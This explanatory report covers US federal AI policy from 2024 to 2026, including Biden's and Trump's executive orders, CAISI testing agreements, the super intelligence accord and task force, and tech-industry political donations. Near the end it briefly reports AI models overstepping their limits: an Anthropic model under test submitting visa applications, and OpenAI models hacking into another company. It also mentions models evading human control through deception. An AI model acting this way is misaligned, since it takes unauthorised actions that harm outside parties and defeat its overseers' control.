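# AI risk advocacy, tech-industry money and US federal AI policy since 2024

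## Biden-era AI policy and the ways money reaches federal policy

US federal policy on artificial intelligence has changed direction twice since 2024. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order and moved the government away from safety rules. In 2026 his administration partly reversed this shift, expanding voluntary tests of the most capable AI models and collecting safety pledges from the companies that make them.

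People who follow the subject disagree about why. Some point to tech-industry money, meaning the campaign donations, election spending, inaugural and other gifts, and lobbying that technology companies, their executives and their investors pay for. Others think officials acted on conviction, above all about rivalry with China. Still others credit AI risk advocacy, the organised effort to make government act on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, with bringing safety back after events had helped its case. The two turns may well have had different causes. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of what the Biden administration had built, how much of it was legally binding, and how a company's money can lawfully reach policymakers.

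### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. It stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down, and it can override state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Congress passed no statute regulating the developers of advanced AI while Biden was president, so nearly all of his AI policy consisted of weaker measures.

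An agency rule comes next in strength. Congress gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency fills in the details. The agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them and publish a final text. Repealing a finished rule takes the same steps, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains, unless Congress strikes the rule down itself. But a new president can halt an unfinished rule on the first day. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, which explains how they read the law, without asking for comments.

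An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. According to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), an order can have the force of law if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president can also revoke an order by signing another. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) uses this sequence to show why policy made by order is less likely to outlast an administration.

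Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump therefore issued another (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review every policy, rule and action that had followed from Biden's.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest form, because in general no agency can punish a company for breaking one. The closest thing to a sanction is that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, can pursue companies whose public claims deceive consumers.

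### What the Biden administration put in place

Biden began with promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

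- "red-team" their models, meaning attack them deliberately to find flaws, with help from outside experts
- share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail
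- give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies' red-teaming was to cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons and a model's capacity to copy itself, as well as everyday harms, including bias and discrimination. But the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market, so they did not cover products the companies were already selling. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

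Biden's AI policy centred on Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Most of its text addresses agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to government in the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The main exception is section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The term means a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such risk: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,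 enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Because nobody can measure such dangers before a model exists, the order used computing power as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach the threshold for a general model.

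Companies above the reporting threshold had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it, who held the model weights, and what their red-team tests had found. The order did not require them to pass those tests or obtain a licence, set no minimum safety standard, and gave the government no new power to stop a release.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce used that power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said the administration had compelled developers to report safety test results.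 The duty was legally binding for about a year. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure production in emergencies, not to supervise software.

Commerce then tried to make the duty more durable. Its proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months and to answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the computing threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Complaints that the reporting duty crushed the industry are hard to reconcile with those figures, though critics could reasonably fear what a later administration might build on it. When Biden left office, Commerce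 had finished neither this rule nor a separate one, based on his emergency economic powers, that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers training powerful models.

The order's civil-rights and labour parts dealt with present-harm concerns, meaning AI's effects already under way, such as discrimination, job loss and invasion of privacy. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights laws against discrimination by automated systems, and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The health department had to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human reviewer. The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers and issue guidance that employers must still pay workers monitored by AI for all the hours they work. Biden could only encourage the Federal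 Trade Commission to act on competition, because the commission is an independent agency.

None of this put a new legal duty on private employers or landlords. Statutes against discrimination and unpaid work already bound them, and those statutes survived the order's repeal. The repeal removed the instruction to agencies to apply them actively to AI. The provisions on frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) did put a new duty on companies, but there was no AI statute to keep that duty in force after the repeal.

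In the days after the order, the Department of Commerce announced a new body for technical work, the AI Safety Institute. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that writes standards and does not regulate companies. Congress provided $10 million for the institute in the 2024 budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. By the order's first anniversary, the department counted about 280 members in the AI safety consortium it had created.

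In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements giving the institute access to major frontier models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Although the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), both were still in effect, on renegotiated terms, in May 2026 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

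The last large piece of Biden's AI policy was a national security memorandum issued in October 2024. Such a memorandum is a presidential directive much like an executive order, and this one instructed agencies but did not bind companies. Biden made the institute the main point of contact for AI developers on voluntary testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. He also told the intelligence agencies to watch for foreign threats to the American AI industry. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had thus combined concerns about China and safety in one policy before Trump returned to office.

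### How money can reach policymakers

American law sets tight limits on some political gifts and none on others. The figures below for gifts to candidates and parties come from the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits* and apply to the 2025–26 election cycle.

| Channel | Legal limit | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a candidate | $3,500 per election from an individual; companies may not give from their own funds | Names of donors who give more than $200 |
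| Company political action committee (PAC), which collects from staff and shareholders | Usually $5,000 per election to each candidate | Donors of more than $200 and all gifts to candidates |
| Gift to a national party committee | $44,300 a year from an individual, plus $132,900 for each special account | Names of donors who give more than $200 |
| Super PAC | None; companies may give | Donors of more than $200, and spending |
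| Dark money group | None on what it receives | Direct election spending, but seldom the donors |
| Inaugural committee | None, though foreign nationals may not give | Donors of $200 or more, within 90 days of the inauguration |
| Lobbying | None | Client, cost, issues, and the agencies or chambers contacted, every quarter |

One person can give a candidate $7,000 in a cycle, because the primary and general elections count separately. That is a small sum in a congressional race. A party's national committee can take $443,000 a year from a single donor, including contributions to its three special accounts. Lobbyists can also collect other people's cheques and pass them on, a practice called bundling. Campaigns must disclose any lobbyist who bundles more than $23,300, according to Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*.

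Very large sums go through super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Court rulings in 2010 allowed this on the reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt the candidate who benefits. A super PAC must name its donors, but a new one can spend heavily in the last weeks of a race and file the names after the vote. Technology money funds super PACs on both sides of the AI dispute. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, favours light rules and draws mainly on the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and on OpenAI's president and his wife. Its rival Public First favours stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

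Dark money groups are nonprofits that can spend on politics without naming their donors, provided politics is not their main purpose. Political Law Briefing (2025) notes that the contribution limits do not apply to them. They can also give to a super PAC, which then names the nonprofit in its report but not the original donor. Any total for political spending on AI is therefore a minimum.

Unlike the rest, inaugural gifts arrive after the election, so they cannot help anyone win it. That leaves goodwill, access, habit or celebration as motives. The inaugural committee must name its donors but does not have to report how it spends the money. Campaign law does not cover gifts to other projects that a president favours, such as building work at the White House.

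Lobbying is the channel closest to the drafting of policy, but its disclosure reports reveal the least about what happened. A company must disclose that it paid someone to contact the Commerce Department about AI and roughly how much, but not which official the lobbyist met or what the lobbyist asked for. The records therefore mostly show payments and dates, and anyone studying the influence of money has to establish its effect on a decision some other way. Paying for a chance to make an argument is legal; federal bribery law applies when someone trades money for an official act.

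### The groups in the dispute

Risk advocates want government to prepare for severe harm from advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the systems. They include researchers, nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, and some people inside the AI companies. They tend to favour testing and mandatory reporting, and some also want a pause in AI development.

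Groups focused on present harms include civil-rights organisations, labour unions, and privacy and consumer advocates. Many supported the Biden order for its sections on discrimination and work, and some regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction that benefits the companies.

Technologists who oppose regulation, including the investor Marc Andreessen, argue that early rules would protect large incumbents, slow a technology with enormous benefits and give China the lead. Many of them have money at stake in the outcome, but this does not show whether they would think differently without it.

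Populist conservatives wary of AI, such as Senator Josh Hawley and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, distrust technology companies and worry about children, jobs and the displacement of human beings. They belong to Trump's coalition, but on AI they often side with people who voted against him.

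## What federal AI policy did from January 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. That ended frontier developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. Until the spring of 2026, the government relied mainly on two voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, to examine unreleased models.

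### A new direction in 2025

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI, and wrote that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The order gave instructions to officials and placed no duty on companies. Officials had to suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, and it published replacements in April 2025. The new rules were meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, meaning those with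 serious effects on people's rights or safety.

In June 2025, three weeks after the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule on chip exports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The center stayed inside NIST, remained AI developers' main contact for voluntary testing, and continued to study whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden access points and covert influence in foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

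The White House published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions to speed up private innovation, expand data centres and power supply, and promote American leadership abroad. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes winning the AI race as the plan's central theme. Like Order 14179, the plan applies mainly to agencies and binds no company.

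Several of its recommendations loosened or redirected oversight. It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. It also called for officials to review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden, and to steer AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

Other recommendations resembled parts of Biden's order. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It backed research into how models work internally and how people can control them. To guard against engineered pathogens, it proposed that laboratories with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Just Security noted that some safety advocates gave many of the recommendations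 qualified support, while technology companies welcomed the promise to cut red tape. But the plan did not revive the reporting duty or propose any test that a model had to pass before release.

Trump signed three further orders on the day the plan appeared. The best known set conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy, and the law firm DWT (2025) describes it as "purporting to prevent 'Woke' AI". The other two covered data centre permits and exports of American AI products.

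In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a group to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers unconstitutional. The order also attached conditions about state AI laws to some federal funding, according to the law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). In addition, Trump told his advisers to work with Congress on a statute that would override state AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster, another law firm, the final text limited that request in ways a first draft had not, for example by exempting state laws on child safety.

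### Recommendations and testing agreements in spring 2026

In its National Policy Framework, published in March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, to protect children who use AI, and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. These recommendations have no legal force.

In April Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which raised the number of participating developers from two to five.

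The new agreements cover evaluation before and after release. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Testers can then see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The agreements extended a Biden-era programme to more companies and kept it voluntary.

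### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the administration for removing Biden's constraints on developers, then acknowledges that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

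Much of the order concerns defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own networks and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Attorney General had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

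Section 3 deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The three agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
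2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. An earlier version of the order gave the government 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

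Developers can decline all of these steps. Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still act under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The testing in Trump's order is narrower than the reporting duty in Biden's, because only hacking ability can make a model "covered". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI can still examine such a model under its own agreements, though Trump did not name the center in the order and gave its parent, NIST, only a consultative role.

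The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, doubted that the agencies in charge were ready. It said CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office, and the White House was seeking a further budget cut of $700 million. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but had little experience with AI. The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree about a danger, so under its terms the developer can go ahead.

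### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version it had opened to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find software flaws. The order was directed at foreign nationals but effectively took both models off the market, Forlini wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models returned.

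Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration then approved a wider release, which came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. That month Google also gave the government a model before its release.

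The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to compulsory licensing, despite what the June order promised. The center is a liberal research group that often criticizes Trump, but the intelligence firm Stratfor reached a similar conclusion in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor wrote that OpenAI had limited its release under pressure from the administration.

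OpenAI confirmed in a statement that it changed its plans because officials asked. The statement does not show that refusing would have hurt the company, though OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor. On the available evidence, officials controlled the timing of two major releases that summer, by legal order for Anthropic and by request for OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether this became a standing practice, because the rules are secret.

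The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, a few weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official told reporters it was final.

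The administration declined to publish the framework. Outsiders do not know how capable a model must be to qualify, which models already do, or which organisations are trusted partners, and smaller AI companies complained that they were not being informed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research group, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials may have had security reasons, since the order classifies the benchmarks, but this would not explain withholding the list of partners or the general procedure. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the unresolved points, including whether American developers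 may still share models with foreign governments.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Four of them had also signed Biden's first set of commitments in July 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed those commitments but not the accord.

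"Super Intelligence" in the accord's title means advanced AI in general, not AI that surpasses human beings. In a separate order the same day, Trump told the federal government to use the phrase in place of "AI", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Its core is what the text calls "four layers of controls and auditing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one of the clearest accounts of them, reproduced in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Each company sets up internal controls to detect problems and conducts its own risk reviews. Outside auditors and evaluators then examine its work, and its board independently reviews the auditors' reports.

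The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", as did Zuckerberg. But Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done.

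On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out how the government should handle AI. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, as its heads. Clayton is the chair. Ferguson is a vice chair, along with the defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz.

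A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force, which had not yet formally met, told AI companies to report any such rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. Clayton and his colleagues warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they had no new rule that let them punish either.

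At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

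Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of security breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Daws reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) that Clayton might instead let the industry create a body to set and enforce its own standards.

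The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the six companies. Stan lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

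These dates make it easier to check whether a company has acted, but are less useful for judging how well. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Companies choose and pay their safety auditors, as they do their financial auditors, but no federal statute sets out what a safety auditor must examine. The minimum standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different safeguards. As of 6 December 2026, none of the deadlines had passed.

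### How far policy returned to its 2024 position

The table compares Biden's order with the two main documents of 2026. For Biden's order it covers only the provisions on frontier models.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data), and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX) |
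| What it asks of them | Reports on training, security, who holds the model weights, and red-team results | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Internal controls, risk reviews, outside audits and board review |
| Whether it binds | Yes, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No | No |
| Who checks | The Commerce Department received the companies' own test results; the AI Safety Institute tested some models by agreement | The NSA decides which models qualify; the NSA, the Treasury and CISA run the benchmarks | Auditors whom the companies hire, and the companies' boards |

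By December 2026 the government had restored much of the voluntary part of Biden's policy. CAISI had testing agreements with more developers than its predecessor had, and the White House was collecting safety pledges again. The subjects it assigned to the science advisers closely resemble the dangers in Biden's order: cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control.

In some ways the Trump administration went further than Biden had. The 2023 commitments included tests by outside experts, but no annual or other formal audit and no review by company boards. Trump's Commerce Department also used a power available to both presidents to force a frontier model off the market, which Biden's officials never did.

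The government did not restore the reporting duty. Under Biden, every developer above a crude but published computing threshold had to give the government the same kinds of information. In 2026 the only clearly binding requirement was a directive to a single company, and other developers could not look up the standard that might apply to them.

The civil-rights and labour parts of Biden's order did not return either. The June order covers cybersecurity, and the accord covers companies' control of their own models. Neither contains anything like Biden's instructions on discrimination, public benefits or workplace monitoring. Biden had also left states free to regulate AI, whereas Trump's order against state AI laws stayed in place alongside the new safety measures.

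## The case that tech-industry money drove the change

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* gives the fullest version of the argument about money. The consumer group, which Ralph Nader founded, contends that technology companies and their owners courted Trump with gifts and praise, and that he gave them much of what they wanted. It cites the December 2025 order against state AI laws, faster construction of data centres, reduced enforcement against technology companies, new federal contracts, and trade pressure on countries that regulate American firms.

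The Campaign Legal Center, whose lawyers work for stricter campaign-finance rules, says in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that the AI industry began giving heavily to Trump's incoming administration in late 2024, gained influence over policy, and then turned to Congress. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method a few years earlier. The center calls Trump's inaugural fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery". The Revolving Door Project, which investigates the business ties of executive-branch officials, focuses more on Trump's appointees. Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser in 2025, of steering policy to the industry's benefit.

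All three groups campaign against corporate influence, so their interpretations need checking, but most of their figures come from public records.

The argument is that companies with a great deal to gain gave unusually large sums to a president who treats such money as his own. It does not depend on anyone having paid a bribe. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes Trump saying of his super PAC's funds, "This is my money that I control", although the law forbids such control. It also lists donors in other industries who got what they wanted soon after giving. In April 2026 the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million. Two days later its executives complained to Trump, at one of his golf courses, about a ban on fruit-flavoured vapes. Trump telephoned the head of the Food and Drug Administration before the meeting ended, and within a week companies could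 sell the vapes.

Crosby and Sims concede that correlation does not prove causation. The tobacco case is stronger than most because they can describe the request and Trump's response to it. They seldom have that much detail about the AI cases.

### Gifts to Trump and his causes

The ledger below lists the main gifts from technology companies, their executives and their investors. Most of the figures come from Public Citizen, which used Federal Election Commission records for election spending. Claypool's *Robo-Trump*, an earlier count for the same group, adds inaugural and ballroom gifts. Gifts to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, also appear in Schouten's *Trump's super PAC in powerful financial position* and NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

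Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison reportedly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump nonprofit that did not have to disclose the gift, and it appears in no official record. Lake (2026), in *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group*, repeats the claim from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the fundraising.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient or purpose | Source |
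|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk and his companies | $291 million | Trump's election and other Republicans, mostly through Musk's own super PAC | Public Citizen |
| 2024 | Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's parent company, and his wife Janine | $100 million | Trump and other Republicans | Public Citizen |
| 2024 | Larry Ellison of Oracle | About $45 million | A nonprofit backing Trump | Lake |
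| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $8.8 million | Trump and other Republicans | Public Citizen |
| 2024 | David Sacks | $400,000 | Groups backing Trump | Public Citizen |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, X, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple | $1 million each | Inauguration | Claypool |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Anthropic | $50,000 | Inauguration | Claypool |
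| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | Public Citizen |
| January 2025 | Meta | $22 million | Trump's future presidential library, as part of a lawsuit settlement | Public Citizen |
| First half of 2025 | Jeffrey Yass | $16 million | MAGA Inc. | Schouten |
| First half of 2025 | Marc Andreessen | $3 million | MAGA Inc. | Schouten |
| 27 June 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million | MAGA Inc. | Schouten |
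| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million | MAGA Inc. | NOTUS |
| 2025 | Google | $22 million | White House ballroom, as part of a lawsuit settlement | Claypool |
| 2025 | Palantir | $2.5 million (reported) | White House ballroom | Claypool |
| 2025 | Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Undisclosed | White House ballroom | Public Citizen |

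The $1 million inaugural gifts drew the most attention, perhaps because several donors stood near Trump at the ceremony, but they are among the smaller contributions. Public Citizen puts the technology sector's share of the inaugural fund at $35 million out of $239 million, not counting cryptocurrency firms. Direct competitors gave the same amount regardless of what each wanted from the government, so the gifts look more like a standard payment for goodwill than an attempt to buy any particular policy.

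MAGA Inc., the super PAC supporting Trump, would have been very large without AI money. It had raised $449.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $9.9 million by 23 November. The five gifts from AI donors in the ledger total $54 million, or about 12% of the money raised. MAGA Inc.'s two largest donors were the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com and Miriam Adelson, whose fortune comes from casinos.

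The Brockmans' gift still stands out. It made up nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July and late December 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. Before September 2025, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. That autumn the couple also gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network. In a post about the MAGA Inc. gift, Brockman praised the administration's "growth-focused mindset" and its willingness to engage with the AI community.

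Trump raised private money for the ballroom. GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape* reports that he has named 37 donors and now expects the project to cost $400 million. Most of the technology donors have not said how much they gave.

### What the $653 million estimate includes

Public Citizen says that "Big Tech" spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. It does not show how it reached that total, but its figures for election spending ($545.5 million), other payments ($73 million) and the inauguration ($35 million) add up to it.

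| Component | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX: election spending since 2024 | $361 million | 55% |
| Jeffrey and Janine Yass: election spending since 2024 | $116 million | 18% |
| All other election donors | $68 million | 10% |
| Lawsuit settlements, a film about Melania Trump, and an event sponsorship | $73 million | 11% |
| Inaugural gifts | $35 million | 5% |

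Musk alone accounts for more than half. He owns an AI company, but in 2024 he also had business interests in rockets, cars and a social network, and strong views on immigration and government spending. In August of that year he publicly supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on AI developers, which most of the industry opposed. It is therefore hard to argue that he spent his $361 million to get weaker AI rules. His money may still have affected AI policy by helping to elect a president whose party had already promised to revoke Biden's order, but nobody has shown that it decided the election.

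Public Citizen identifies Yass as an investor in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. His obvious business interest was TikTok's survival in the United States, which a 2024 law had put in doubt. Without Musk and Yass, the estimate falls to about $176 million.

Much of the remainder has no stated link to AI either. Google and Meta paid $44 million of it to settle lawsuits Trump brought over their suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot of January 2021. It also includes $28 million that Public Citizen estimates Melania Trump received from Amazon's purchase of a documentary about her. Public Citizen counts these payments because they may well have been attempts to please the president, but they are weak evidence of what the companies wanted from AI policy.

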